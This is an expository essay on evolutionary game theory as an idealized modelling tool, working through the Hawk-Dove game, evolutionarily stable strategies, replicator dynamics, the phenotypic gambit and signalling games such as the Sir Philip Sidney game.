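# Evolutionary Game Theory Models as Idealized Tools: What They Leave Out and What They Explain

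## What an evolutionary game model contains and what it assumes

Evolutionary game theory is a family of mathematical models in which members of a population follow fixed strategies and earn payoffs from meeting one another, and each strategy becomes more or less common according to the payoffs it earns. Biologists built the first of these models around 1970 to study fights between animals, and within a decade they had applied them to parental care, dispersal and hermaphroditism. Economists and philosophers now use the same models to study conventions, fairness and moral norms. The models all describe frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a trait depends on how common the trait and its rivals are. For example, whether an animal benefits from starting a fight depends on how many of its neighbours will fight back, whereas a thicker coat helps it through the winter whatever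 coats its neighbours have.

An evolutionary game model needs a game, a population to play it, payoffs, and a rule by which the payoffs change the population. A game is specified by its players, the strategies open to them, and what each player gets from every combination of strategies, as O'Connor explains in *Games in the Philosophy of Biology*. Classical game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised in the 1940s for conflicts between people, works out what a rational player would choose. The evolutionary version does not assume that players are rational. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), John Maynard Smith, the British biologist who did most to establish the theory, wrote that "natural selection replaces reason". O'Connor gives the example of bacteria, which send chemical signals to their neighbours without weighing the pros and cons. An individual's strategy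 is a trait, much like its colouring, and the model describes the population entirely by the share of its members that use each strategy.

The payoff is the number that a strategy earns from an encounter. Payoffs are notoriously hard to assign when the players are people, because someone has to place money, injury and death on a single scale. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, argued that biology avoids this difficulty, at least in principle, because whatever an animal gains or suffers in a contest can be measured by its effect on reproductive success. The payoff measures a difference, so when two birds want the same territory, the payoff for winning is the reproductive success a bird can expect there minus what it can expect in the next-best place. A loser with a payoff of zero may still raise offspring elsewhere. Social scientists read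 the payoff as money, satisfaction or some other measure of success.

The remaining part, the rule of change, can be very simple. If offspring use their parent's strategy, a strategy with an above-average payoff will make up a larger share of the next generation.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The best-known model of this kind was developed to explain why animals often show restraint when they fight. Males of many snake species wrestle each other without using their fangs. Arabian oryx have horns that point so far backwards that two males must kneel to fight. Since the winner gains mates or territory, one might expect natural selection to produce the most damaging weapons and the most ruthless use of them. The usual answer in the 1960s was that unrestrained fighting would harm the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, objected that this answer presupposes group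 selection, which they thought was effective only in rather special circumstances. They looked instead for an advantage to the individual animal.

In the Hawk-Dove game two animals of one species contest a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove displays, and retreats if the other attacks. Injury costs C. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V and an even chance of losing C, which averages (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole resource, and two Doves share it. With V = 6 and C = 10 the payoffs are these:

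| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk earns | (V − C)/2 = −2 | V = 6 |
| A Dove earns | 0 | V/2 = 3 |

In a population of Doves a single Hawk earns 6 where everyone else earns 3, so Hawks spread. In a population of Hawks nearly every opponent is a Hawk, and a lone Dove does better with its 0 than the others do with −2, so Doves spread. To find where this stops, let p be the share of Hawks and suppose that animals meet at random. A Hawk then earns −2p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 8p, on average, and a Dove earns 3(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 0.6, which is V/C, and at that point Hawks and Doves alike earn 1.2. With fewer Hawks than 60% it pays to be a Hawk; with more, it pays to be a Dove. (Had V been larger than C, Hawk would have been the better strategy against every opponent, and Doves would have vanished.)

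Everyone in a population of Doves would earn 3, two and a half times as much as at this balance, but a single Hawk could invade such a population. Fighting also continues at the balance. With 60% Hawks, 36% of contests are between two Hawks and end in an injury. Restraint becomes the norm only when an injury does much more harm than the prize is worth. If C rises to 60, Hawks fall to 10% of the population and fights between them fall to 1% of contests.

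A population can reach 60% Hawk play if six animals in ten are Hawks for life and the rest are Doves, or if every animal plays Hawk six times in ten. Game theorists call always playing Hawk or always playing Dove a pure strategy, and playing each with some probability a mixed strategy.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. The Hawk-Dove game has two in pure strategies. In one, the first player is a Hawk and the second a Dove, and in the other the roles are reversed. The Hawk would drop from 6 to 3 by turning Dove, and the Dove from 0 to −2 by turning Hawk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) says the game has no pure-strategy equilibria, but that is true only of symmetric equilibria, in which both players do the same thing. Animals in the basic model cannot reach the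 two asymmetric equilibria because they cannot tell which of them is the "first" player. If they have a cue, such as who arrived earlier, they can use the strategy "Hawk if owner, Dove if intruder". Maynard Smith showed in 1974 that such a cue can settle contests without fighting even if it has no bearing on who would win a fight.

This one-move game with two strategies is a later simplification of a computer simulation that Maynard Smith and Price reported in 1973, as Grodwohl and Parker (2023) recount in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*. Many accounts, including Veit (2025) in *Modelling Evolution*, credit the game to the 1973 paper itself, which Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, point out is strictly speaking incorrect. The simulation covered longer contests, in which an animal could at each move use a conventional tactic, use a dangerous one,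 or retreat. Five strategies met in all fifteen pairings, with 2,000 contests per pairing. Winning earned an animal 60 points, serious injury lost it 100, and each dangerous move had a one-in-ten chance of causing such an injury. Hawk, which always used the dangerous tactic, averaged −19.5 against its own kind. Mouse, which fled from the first dangerous move, averaged +19.5 against Hawk, so Mice could invade a population of Hawks. Maynard Smith and Price singled out Retaliator, which fights conventionally unless attacked and then hits back, as stable. They acknowledged how much this result depended on the numbers. With a nine-in-ten chance of injury from each dangerous move, Hawk would have been stable.

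### Stability and change

The lasting contribution of the 1973 paper was a definition. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Write E(S, T) for the payoff that strategy S earns against strategy T. Then S is an ESS if, for every other strategy T, one of two conditions holds:

- E(S, S) > E(T, S), so that the newcomer does worse than the residents against the residents; or
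- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T), so that the newcomer does equally well against the residents, but the residents do better against the newcomer than it does against itself.

The second condition matters in the Hawk-Dove game. Every strategy earns exactly 1.2 against opponents who play Hawk 60% of the time, so the first condition fails for all newcomers. But if newcomers play Hawk with some other probability q, a resident earns 5(0.6 − q)² more against a newcomer than another newcomer does. This difference is always positive, so the mixture is an ESS.

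Retaliator does not meet the conditions for an ESS. Neither Mouse nor Retaliator attacks first, so their fights stay conventional and each scores 29 points against either type. Mice among Retaliators are therefore at no disadvantage under either condition, and their numbers can drift upwards. Maynard Smith and Price noticed that Mouse did equally well but still called Retaliator an ESS.

An ESS is a static notion. It is a test for a population that has already arrived, and it leaves open how a population might get there. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the motion. They imagined haploid individuals, which carry one set of genes instead of two, each using one pure strategy for life and producing offspring that use it too. Let nᵢ be the number of individuals with strategy i, and let the payoff fᵢ be the rate at which each of them adds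 new individuals. The group then grows at the rate fᵢnᵢ, and the whole population, of size N, at the rate FN, where F is the average payoff. Differentiating the share xᵢ = nᵢ/N gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − F).

This is the replicator equation, and the process it describes is called replicator dynamics. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. For the Hawk-Dove game with the numbers above, the equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3 − 5p). When Hawks make up 10% of the population, the last factor is 2.5 and their share grows. At 90% it is −1.5 and their share shrinks, and at 60% it is zero and their share stays constant. From any starting mixture of the two types, the population moves to 60% Hawks. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a strategy that nobody uses stays unused, however well it would do, until mutation or migration introduces it.

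Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from degenerate cases, a population displaced slightly from an ESS returns to it under this equation. They also constructed a three-strategy game in which a population settles at a point that is not an ESS. In games with two strategies, the static test and the equation always agree.

### Abstractions and idealizations

The Hawk-Dove game doesn't specify the species, the kind of resource, or what the fighting looks like. Leaving out such features without saying anything false about them is abstraction. Idealization is building in an assumption known to be false of the target, the real system or pattern that the modeller wants to learn about. The philosopher Arnon Levy draws much the same distinction in *Idealization and abstraction* (2018), between omitting detail and deliberately creating a mismatch between a description and the world. A modeller can add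 detail to an abstract description and everything already in it stays true, but correcting an idealization means removing or replacing a false assumption, and the model's result may no longer hold without it.

The line between omitting something and assuming something false is harder to see in a working model than in the definitions. The Hawk-Dove game leaves out where animals live, but calculating a Hawk's payoff as 6 − 8p requires assuming that an animal's chance of meeting a Hawk is exactly p, wherever the animal lives. That assumption is false of any species whose members mostly meet their neighbours.

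Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, count seven idealizations in the basic game:

- The population is infinite, so that luck never changes the share of a strategy.
- Animals meet at random, whereas real ones compete mostly with those nearby.
- Reproduction is asexual, even when the target species has two sexes.
- Contests are symmetric: neither animal is the stronger, and neither is the owner.
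- Contests are pairwise, and no third animal joins in.
- Payoffs are constant, the same for every animal and at every meeting.
- Winning the resource translates perfectly into reproductive success.

Biologists saw most of this from the start. Geoff Parker, who had spent his doctorate watching male dung flies fight over females, was already drafting a theory of contests when the 1973 paper appeared. The assumption of symmetry bothered him because, in the fights he had observed, one male was generally larger or already held the female. Later models replace other assumptions on the list. In the many-player version in *The effects of herding and dispersal behaviour on the evolution of cooperation*, one Hawk in a group wins the prize and every other Hawk bears the cost of losing. With V = 6 and C = 10, three Hawks who meet would average about −4.7 each, against −2 for a pair, so Hawks do worse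 when more of them meet. Király, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, dropped the assumption of constant payoffs. Their animals have an evolving fighting ability, which determines the chance of winning an escalated fight and the cost of losing one, so selection changes the payoff table as well as the strategies.

The replicator equation also rests on an assumption that few of its users state. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, observe that the equation makes the game the only source of differences in reproduction. Without the contests, Hawks and Doves would multiply at the same rate. If Doves, for reasons unconnected with fighting, instead reproduce faster than Hawks by one unit on the payoff scale, the balance moves from 60% Hawks to 40%, although the payoff table is unchanged. A large enough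 advantage of this sort can preserve a strategy that the game alone would eliminate. A field biologist may therefore be unable to predict the mixture even from a perfectly measured payoff table.

### Origins, and the dispute over what the model explains

In 1930, before evolutionary game theory had a name, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher explained why so many species produce sons and daughters in about equal numbers. His argument had the form of a game, though he did not describe it as one. Richard Lewontin applied game theory to evolution explicitly in 1961, with a species as one player and nature as the other. Maynard Smith objected that this tacitly assumed group selection, and Lewontin later lost faith in the approach. The second attempt began with George Price, who knew the Cold War literature on deterrence well and in 1968 sent *Nature* a long manuscript on antlers and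 combat. Maynard Smith refereed it, was impressed, and eventually wrote their joint paper of 1973. The mathematician Peter Taylor took up the subject after hearing Maynard Smith lecture in Canada in 1975, and the equation he published with Leo Jonker in 1978 connected the theory to the mathematics of dynamical systems. Some economists thought the biologists' version repeated what they already had. By Grodwohl and Parker's account, its main influence on economics came well after the early 1980s, when economists were looking for ways to choose among the several equilibria a game may have. Philosophers adopted the models to study meaning, convention and the social contract, and O'Connor notes that many of them have criticised these tools while using them.

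Much of that criticism concerns how far the models are from real animals. Magnus Enquist, a Swedish biologist and lifelong naturalist, at first thought the Hawk-Dove game failed to capture how animals fight, but later came to value it as a guide to clear thinking. Maynard Smith and Price had themselves warned that real conflicts are "vastly more complex" than their simulated ones. They set out only to learn whether individual selection could account for restraint "even in theory", but their conclusion went further, stating that individual selection "can explain" why animals so rarely use dangerous weapons against their own species.

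Philosophers have since disagreed about which of these statements to take at face value. Elliott Sober calls the Hawk-Dove model a plausible explanation of why a population has the make-up it has. Rohwer and Rice reply that the process in the model has never occurred in a real population and never could. They conclude that the model is not an explanation, although they grant that it gives biologists some understanding of restraint in combat. Both sides accept the arithmetic and the list of idealizations, but they disagree about what, if anything, the model explains if it is false of every real population.

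## Leaving out the genes

In the Hawk-Dove game, a Hawk's offspring are Hawks. Most real animals inherit a reshuffled half of each of two parents' genes, and many genes influence their behaviour, so an aggressive father may have timid sons. In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen named the working assumption that these details of inheritance do not matter the phenotypic gambit. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, including its behaviour, as opposed to its genes. Someone who accepts the gambit predicts how selection will change a trait from the payoffs alone, as if offspring always inherited their parent's strategy and mutation reliably supplied the alternatives.

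The assumption came to dominate the study of animal behaviour, as Van Cleve (2023) recounts in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*. Maynard Smith acknowledged in 1978 that ESS models assume a simple genetic basis, but he thought the resulting limits biologically reasonable. Biologists also had little choice, since they rarely knew which genes affected the behaviour they were studying. Richard Lewontin, cited by Rice (2012) in *Optimality Explanations*, instead regarded models that ignore genetics as useful for the time being, to be replaced as knowledge of the genes improves.

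### A population that gets stuck

A small change to the Hawk-Dove game makes the gambit fail. With V = 6 and C = 10, the game predicts 60% Hawks. Now suppose that a single gene with two variants, or alleles, A and a, determines how an animal fights. Each animal has two copies of the gene, one from each parent. Animals with one copy of each allele, called heterozygotes, play Hawk, and AA and aa animals play Dove. If mating is random and a makes up a fraction q of all copies, then a fraction 2q(1 − q) of the offspring are heterozygotes. This fraction has a maximum of 1/2, at q = 1/2, so Hawks can never exceed 50% of the animals born.

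Selection takes the population up to that ceiling and leaves it there. While a is rare, nearly all its copies are in Hawks, which earn more than Doves as long as Hawks are below 60%, so a spreads. As it becomes more common, more of its copies end up in aa Doves. At q = 1/2, exactly half the copies of each allele are in Hawks, and neither allele has an advantage. Hawks then earn 2.0 and Doves 1.5. Hawks would keep increasing under the replicator equation, but here they do not, because half of a Hawk's offspring are Hawks whatever its mate, and so are half of a Dove's. Although behaviour in this population is entirely genetic, a biologist who compared parents with their offspring would find no resemblance in behaviour.

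Human resistance to malaria follows a similar pattern. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against the disease, two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia, and people with no copy are unprotected. Birch points out in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that where the sickle-cell and normal alleles persist together, many people do not have the phenotype that would maximize their fitness.

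Sexual inheritance does not always prevent a population from reaching the predicted share of Hawks. If only aa animals play Hawk, the share of Hawks is q², and the population reaches 60% when a makes up about 77% of copies. Even if only heterozygotes play Hawk, the population can reach the predicted share when that share is low enough. If C rises to 15, the prediction falls to 40% Hawks, which heterozygotes can supply, and the population settles there with a at either 28% or 72% of copies. In 1982 the mathematical biologist Ilan Eshel proved a general result for traits that depend on one gene, which Van Cleve (2020) describes in *Building a synthetic basis for kin selection and evolutionary game theory*. A population near an ESS will return to it, provided that the rule connecting genes to behaviour allows some mixture of alleles to produce the ESS.

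### The streetcar argument

The population in the example is stuck only because it has just two alleles. If a mutation creates a third allele, B, that makes every carrier play Hawk, B will spread, because its carriers earn 2.0 while it is rare and the population average is 1.75. It stops spreading when Hawks reach 60%. B then makes up about 11% of copies, and every animal earns 1.2, as the original game predicted. Carriers of a mutation that made them play Dove would earn 1.5, less than the average, so that mutation would disappear. Mutations of both kinds may occur, but selection keeps the ones that bring the population closer to the phenotypic prediction.

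Suppose that the new allele, unlike B, produces Hawks only in combination with a different allele, as the original two do. Its first carriers are all heterozygotes, so it still spreads. Three such alleles in equal numbers would make up to 67% of the population Hawks, enough for a target of 60%. With n alleles of this kind, the maximum is 1 − 1/n. If an injury did only slightly more harm than the prize did good, and the target were therefore 90% Hawks, the population would need ten alleles. How long the obstacle lasts therefore depends on the genetics, even if selection favors movement toward the target throughout.

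In 1996 the theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein developed this idea into his streetcar theory of evolution. He wrote, in a passage that Birch quotes, that an evolving population "may reach several temporary stops that depend strongly on genetic detail". The final stop depends mainly on selection among phenotypes, and Hammerstein argued that it will be a Nash equilibrium. Theorists distinguish short-term evolution, in which an existing set of alleles moves towards a balance, from long-term evolution, in which successive mutations carry a population from one balance to another. Bergman, Eshel and Feldman (1997) used this distinction to separate the subjects of two rival approaches. Most of population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change, concerns short-term evolution, while long-term evolution provides the link to game theory.

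Eshel and the geneticist Marcus Feldman had worked out the central mathematics in 1984. They took a population at rest, with a trait that depended on two genes, and asked whether a new allele could spread in it. Write w(x, y) for the reproductive success of an animal that plays Hawk with probability x in a population whose members do so, on average, with probability y. Let x̂ be the average in the existing population and xₘ the average among carriers of the new allele, taken over all the genetic backgrounds in which the allele finds itself. While the allele is rare, its share of the population is multiplied in each generation by

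λ = w(xₘ, x̂) / w(x̂, x̂).

In the example x̂ is 0.5, and xₘ is 1 because every carrier of B is a Hawk. If everything other than contests gives each animal a reproductive success of 10, λ is 12/11.75, or about 1.02. The frequency of B then grows by roughly 2% a generation, so B takes more than 200 generations to go from one copy in 10,000 to one in 100.

A new allele fails to spread if λ is below 1. If this holds for every possible mutant, the population satisfies the first of the two conditions in the definition of an ESS. Recombination, the reshuffling of genes between generations, affects which genetic backgrounds the new allele lands in, and so the value of xₘ, but the test is the same at every rate of recombination. Eshel and Feldman derived from this that if no new allele can upset a genetic balance, the behaviour it produces is an ESS. Conversely, if the existing alleles settle into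 a balance that produces an ESS, no new allele can upset it. Van Cleve thinks later work by Uri Liberman probably extends the result from two genes to any finite number.

### Selection on several genes

An older body of work seems to point the other way. In 1964 the mathematician P. A. P. Moran constructed a model with two genes in which natural selection lowers the average fitness of the population, which settles far from any maximum. Warren Ewens in 1968 and Samuel Karlin in 1975 obtained similar results. A simpler case than Moran's shows how average fitness can fall under selection. The animals in it carry one copy of each of two genes. Those with the matching combinations AB and ab have a reproductive success of 12, and those with the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have only 8. If the population starts with equal numbers of AB and ab and mates at random, half of all matings join the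 two types. If the genes also pass to offspring independently, half the young from those matings are mismatched. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and average fitness drops from 12 to 11, although selection favours the matching combinations throughout.

This work poses only a limited challenge to the gambit, because an ESS need not maximize average fitness. Even in the basic Hawk-Dove game, average fitness falls as Hawks spread among Doves. But the mechanism Moran identified can also undermine predictions about strategies. When one gene's effect depends on which others accompany it, types that do better than average may not become more common, so a population may not settle at an ESS even if its alleles could produce one.

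Moran's conclusion and Eshel and Feldman's are both correct, because Moran followed selection on a fixed set of alleles, while Eshel and Feldman asked whether a mutation could move a population away from where selection had brought it. Eshel and Feldman's theorem identifies where evolution can end, but not how a population gets there. Huttegger and Zollman stress the same limit of the ESS test in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*.

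### What the long-term result requires

Van Cleve lists the assumptions behind the theorem. Some, such as a large population and random meetings in pairs, are familiar from the Hawk-Dove game. The animals must also choose between just two behaviours, and payoffs must change in proportion to the probability of choosing each one. With three or more behaviours, as in rock-paper-scissors, a population may move away from an ESS even before a new mutation appears. Franz Weissing, who worked on the long-term theory alongside Hammerstein, saw this as a potentially serious limitation. The assumption about payoffs suits games like Hawk-Dove but often fails for traits such as body size, where an extra gram may help a small animal and burden a large one.

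The theorem also assumes that mutations are so rare that each one either disappears or brings the population to a new equilibrium before the next arises. In a common version of the theory, which Van Cleve described in 2020, a mutation must either replace the existing allele entirely or vanish. This assumption excludes populations in which selection permanently maintains several alleles, as it appears to do with immune-system genes in primates.

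Rare mutations take a long time to remove genetic obstacles, and the game has to stay the same in the meantime. In *Optimality and Evolutionary Stability under Short-Term and Long-Term Selection*, Eshel and Feldman (2001) expected the phenotypic prediction to hold only if selection on the trait "remains invariant during the slow process of transitions between genetic equilibria". In a population that has recently colonized a new habitat, they expected a short-term balance that later mutations could still upset. If the value of the prize in the example changed every hundred generations, allele B would still be rare when the next change came.

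For some traits, the genetics determines which stable state a population reaches as well as how long it takes to get there. Sex ratios are the clearest case. In a large population that mates at random, the stable ratio is one son to one daughter if the gene that controls it sits on an ordinary chromosome. A gene on the Y chromosome passes only to a male's sons, so a variant that makes him father more sons will spread and shift the ratio away from one to one. In some insects, such as bees and ants, males develop from unfertilized eggs, and the stable ratio can also differ from one to one. A modeller who knows the payoffs but not which chromosome carries the gene therefore cannot predict the stable ratio.

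In another example from Van Cleve, the evolving trait is the mutation rate. When the environment switches back and forth every 50 generations, the stable rate is about one mutation in 50 generations if the gene controlling the rate is always inherited with the gene that the environment acts on. The stable rate falls as recombination separates the two genes more often, and at some point it drops abruptly to zero.

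In *The phenotypic gambit*, the philosopher Hannah Rubin (2016) argues that the way genes produce behaviour can change the course of evolution qualitatively, and that a model of phenotypes alone can neither predict nor explain the difference. Rubin concludes that phenotypic predictions do not robustly agree with the actual dynamics, even in the long term. This objection is stronger than the complaint that mutations are slow, and the sex ratio gives it some support. The Eshel-Feldman theorem still holds wherever its assumptions do, but it cannot justify the gambit for traits in general.

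### Testing the gambit

The heterozygote example suggests a field test. At a mixed ESS, the strategies in a population have the same average payoff. If Hawks consistently left more offspring than Doves but did not become more common, an obvious possible explanation would be the way the behaviour is inherited. Comparing parents with offspring would help to test this. If offspring did not resemble their parents, the behaviour could still have a genetic basis, but the assumption that strategies breed true would be badly wrong for that population.

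A weaker test is to make a prediction without any genetics and see how close it comes. Parker did this for dung flies, in a model that Rice describes in detail. When a female mates with two males, the second fertilizes about 80% of the eggs, so a male guards his mate before looking for another. Searching and guarding took 156 minutes on average. Longer copulation fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays the search for the next female. The model predicts that a male fertilizes the most eggs per minute of the whole cycle if he copulates for 41 minutes, and the flies actually averaged 36 minutes. The model assumes that offspring copy their parents' behaviour exactly, as if the flies reproduced asexually, so that it can treat the optimum as the point where evolution stops.

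The prediction was within five minutes of the observed time, which suggests that genetics had not kept the flies far from the optimum. It does not show that the flies' genetics resembled what the model assumes, because many systems of inheritance could have produced the same result. The remaining gap might come from inheritance, measurement error, or a disadvantage of mating that Parker left out. Rice points out more generally that an accurate prediction alone cannot confirm that any part of a model is true of the animals it describes.

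### Who has to show that the genes do not matter

Grafen later tried to justify the gambit more rigorously with mathematical links between changes in gene frequency and the choice of an optimal strategy. Birch finds that these links do not establish a biologically significant principle of maximization. He suspects that theory alone cannot yield a universal principle of that sort, because whether mutations remove a genetic obstacle depends on how often they occur and how quickly the environment changes. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions and then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions.

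That puts the burden on whoever uses the model to predict or explain a particular trait. The burden is light if ordinary inheritance can produce the predicted mixture directly, as when several genes each add a little to an animal's tendency to fight. It is also fairly light for an old trait in a large population whose circumstances have changed little. It is much heavier for a recent conflict, for any precise figure such as 60%, and for a trait like the sex ratio, where different genes in the same animal gain from different outcomes.

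When Grafen named the gambit, a modeller who could not meet this burden often had to ignore the genes. Van Cleve observes that genetic data are now abundant for many species, and that an analysis independent of genetics cannot use them. The test for whether a new allele can spread can use these data. It works in principle for any system of inheritance that a modeller can write down, and the resulting ESS will usually depend on the genetic details of that system.

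## Why a stable state may never be reached

A population may fail to reach an ESS for reasons other than genetics. Even if offspring copy their parents exactly, selection may take the population to a different state or keep it changing forever.

Every ESS is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics, meaning that a population displaced slightly from it returns. But as Taylor and Jonker's three-strategy game showed, other states can be asymptotically stable too. A game with these payoffs shows how:

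| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A earns | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| B earns | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| C earns | −1 | 3 | 0 |

A population of A's is the game's only ESS, since A earns 0 against A while B and C earn less. But in an equal mixture of all three, each strategy earns 2/3, and a population pushed slightly away from this mixture spirals back to it. The mixture fails the ESS test because A's earn 0 against each other, whereas the residents average −4/3 against A. Extra A's multiply at first, but B's become rarer as they do. A earns most against B, so A's earnings soon drop and their numbers fall again. The ESS test misses this reversal because it holds the residents' proportions fixed. A biologist who looked only for ESSs would predict a population of A's, but a population that began near the equal mixture would never come to consist of A's alone.

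A state's basin of attraction is the set of starting populations from which a dynamic leads to that state. Here both the ESS and the mixture have one, and the ESS test gives no information about the size of either basin.

### Endless cycles

Some games have no ESS. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the only Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Every strategy scores 0 on average against this mixture, so a newcomer does as well as the residents. To be an ESS, the mixture would then have to score more against the newcomer than the newcomer scores against itself, but both average 0.

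If r, p and s are the shares of rock, paper and scissors, the replicator equation gives

dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r).

Rock grows when scissors outnumber paper, paper grows when rock outnumbers scissors, and scissors grow when paper outnumbers rock. The product of the three shares, r × p × s, never changes, so a population cannot settle unless it starts at the equal mixture. If it starts with 50% rock and 25% of each of the others, paper will rise to 50%, then scissors, then rock again. Each share swings between 50% and about 19% forever.

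This cycle repeats unchanged only if a win raises fitness by exactly as much as a loss lowers it. If a win has the larger effect, the swings shrink and the equal mixture becomes an ESS. If a loss has the larger effect, the swings widen until each strategy in turn almost takes over.

Maynard Smith knew of no real species in this situation, though biologists later found it in side-blotched lizards and in bacteria. He accepted that when a game has no ESS, or more than one, biologists must study "change as well as constancy". They can detect either problem from the ESS analysis itself. But Huttegger and Zollman argue, mainly with examples from signalling, that the method has also misled biologists where they saw no reason for caution.

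### Signalling without conflict

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest signalling game in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees the signal, but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players earn 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. The signals initially have no meaning. If the states are sun and rain and the signals are red and blue, a population can communicate perfectly by using red for rain and blue for sun, or the reverse. Lewis called such arrangements signalling systems. The game has two signalling systems when there are two states and six when there are three, and these are its only ESSs.

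This game has several ESSs, but that seems not to matter because communication is perfect at every one of them. The biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki wrote in 2005 that honest signalling "would be expected" between individuals with identical interests. They are right when there are two equally likely states, because practically every starting population then evolves a signalling system under the replicator dynamics.

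The result changes if sun is nine times as likely as rain. Suppose that half the senders always send red and the other half always send blue. A receiver who ignores the signals and always prepares for sun is right 90% of the time. One who takes blue to mean sun and red to mean rain is right 50% of the time. Selection therefore favours receivers who ignore signals, and as long as receivers ignore them, senders gain nothing by making signals informative. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, because senders treat the states alike. When the two states are equally likely, both kinds of receiver are right half the time, so those who follow signals lose nothing, and they do better as soon as some senders become reliable. Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that a population is more likely to end up pooling when the odds are more unequal.

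With three equally likely states, a population can also get stuck in partial communication. If snow and a green signal are added, senders might use red for both sun and rain, and either blue or green for snow. Receivers are then always right about snow but have to guess after red, so they are right two-thirds of the time. Three signals would be enough for perfect communication, but blue and green both mean snow. A sender who tried green for sun would get the response to snow and no payoff, and a receiver who took green to mean sun would be wrong whenever others used it for snow. In simulations with three equally likely states, 5% of starting populations ended in this kind of partial communication.

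Few biologists would worry about a 5% failure rate. Unequal odds are a more serious problem, since sun and rain, or danger and safety, are rarely equally common. The outcome also depends on which process the modeller assumes. Mutation can free every population from pooling at some rates but not at others, and simulations of finite populations also give mixed results. When Zollman placed individuals on a grid and let them signal only to their neighbours, every run ended with both signalling systems side by side, which is not an ESS. Elliott Wagner studied a game in which sender and receiver never agree on the best act. Equilibrium analysis predicts no communication in this game, but under the replicator dynamics partial communication appears, collapses and reappears chaotically.

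### Signals that cost something

Biologists have paid more attention to cases in which a sender could gain by lying. For instance, if peahens prefer healthy males, sickly males would benefit from looking healthy, and peahens would then benefit from ignoring appearances. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals such as the peacock's train remain reliable because they are handicaps that only a male in good condition can bear. Many biologists resisted this handicap principle until 1990, when Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to vindicate it.

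Males in Grafen's model choose how strongly to advertise, and females see the advertisement but not the quality behind it. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) presents a version in which a male of quality q who advertises at level a survives with probability qᵃ. One more unit of advertising halves the survival chances of a male with q = 0.5, but reduces those of a male with q = 0.9 by only a tenth. Higher-quality males therefore gain from advertising more strongly, and females can judge quality from the advertisement.

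Maynard Smith reduced the idea to a smaller game in 1991. He named it after Sir Philip Sidney, the Elizabethan soldier who is said to have given his water to another wounded man. A child is either needy or healthy, and only the child knows which. It can stay silent or send a signal, which lowers its fitness by c. The parent then decides whether to give it food, which lowers the parent's own fitness by d. A child with the food has a fitness of 1. Without it, a needy child has 1 − a and a healthy one 1 − b, where a is larger than b. Because they are related, each counts the other's fitness at a fraction k of its own.

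Take a = 0.8, b = 0.4, d = 0.3 and k = 0.5. Feeding a needy child is worth 0.4 to the parent, more than the 0.3 it costs, but feeding a healthy child is worth only 0.2. A healthy child still wants the food, which brings it 0.4 at the price of 0.15, half its parent's loss. The net gain is 0.25 for a healthy child and 0.65 for a needy one. If the signal costs anything between these two figures, only needy children will pay for it, and the parent can trust it. In general, honest signalling requires

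a ≥ c + kd ≥ b,

together with a ≥ d/k ≥ b, which ensures that the parent wants to feed needy children and no others. With a healthy child tempted to lie and a signal this costly, honest signalling is the game's only ESS. Neither of Maynard Smith's warning signs is present.

In 1997, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann's *Is costly signalling too costly?* showed that honest signalling can leave both parent and child worse off than no signalling. Suppose that six children in ten are needy and that the signal costs 0.3. If no child signals, the parent does best to feed every child. When each counts the other's fitness at one half, the parent then earns 1.20 and the child 1.35. With honest signalling, they earn 1.15 and 1.07. Bergstrom and Lachmann thought it would be odd for evolution to lead from the better stable state to the worse one. But evolution can lower the average payoff, as it does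 when Hawks spread among Doves, so finding out whether a population would move to honest signalling required following the dynamics.

### How often honesty evolves

In simulations published in 2010, Huttegger and Zollman found that populations were more likely to evolve pooling than honest signalling in games with a conflict of interest, even when honest signalling was the only ESS. In some of these games, fewer than 20% of random starting populations evolved honest signalling. Pooling was a problem even when parent and child were clones with no conflict of interest, especially when children were nearly always or hardly ever needy.

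A population may never reach a stable state because signalling benefits a needy child only if enough parents already respond, and responding benefits parents only if signals are already informative. With the numbers above, a needy child loses 0.3 by signalling and gains 0.65 from the food, so a signal must raise its chance of getting food by more than 46 percentage points to be worthwhile. If signalling took away 0.6, the signal would have to raise that chance by 92 points. Until most parents respond, the loss that deters children from lying also deters needy children from signalling.

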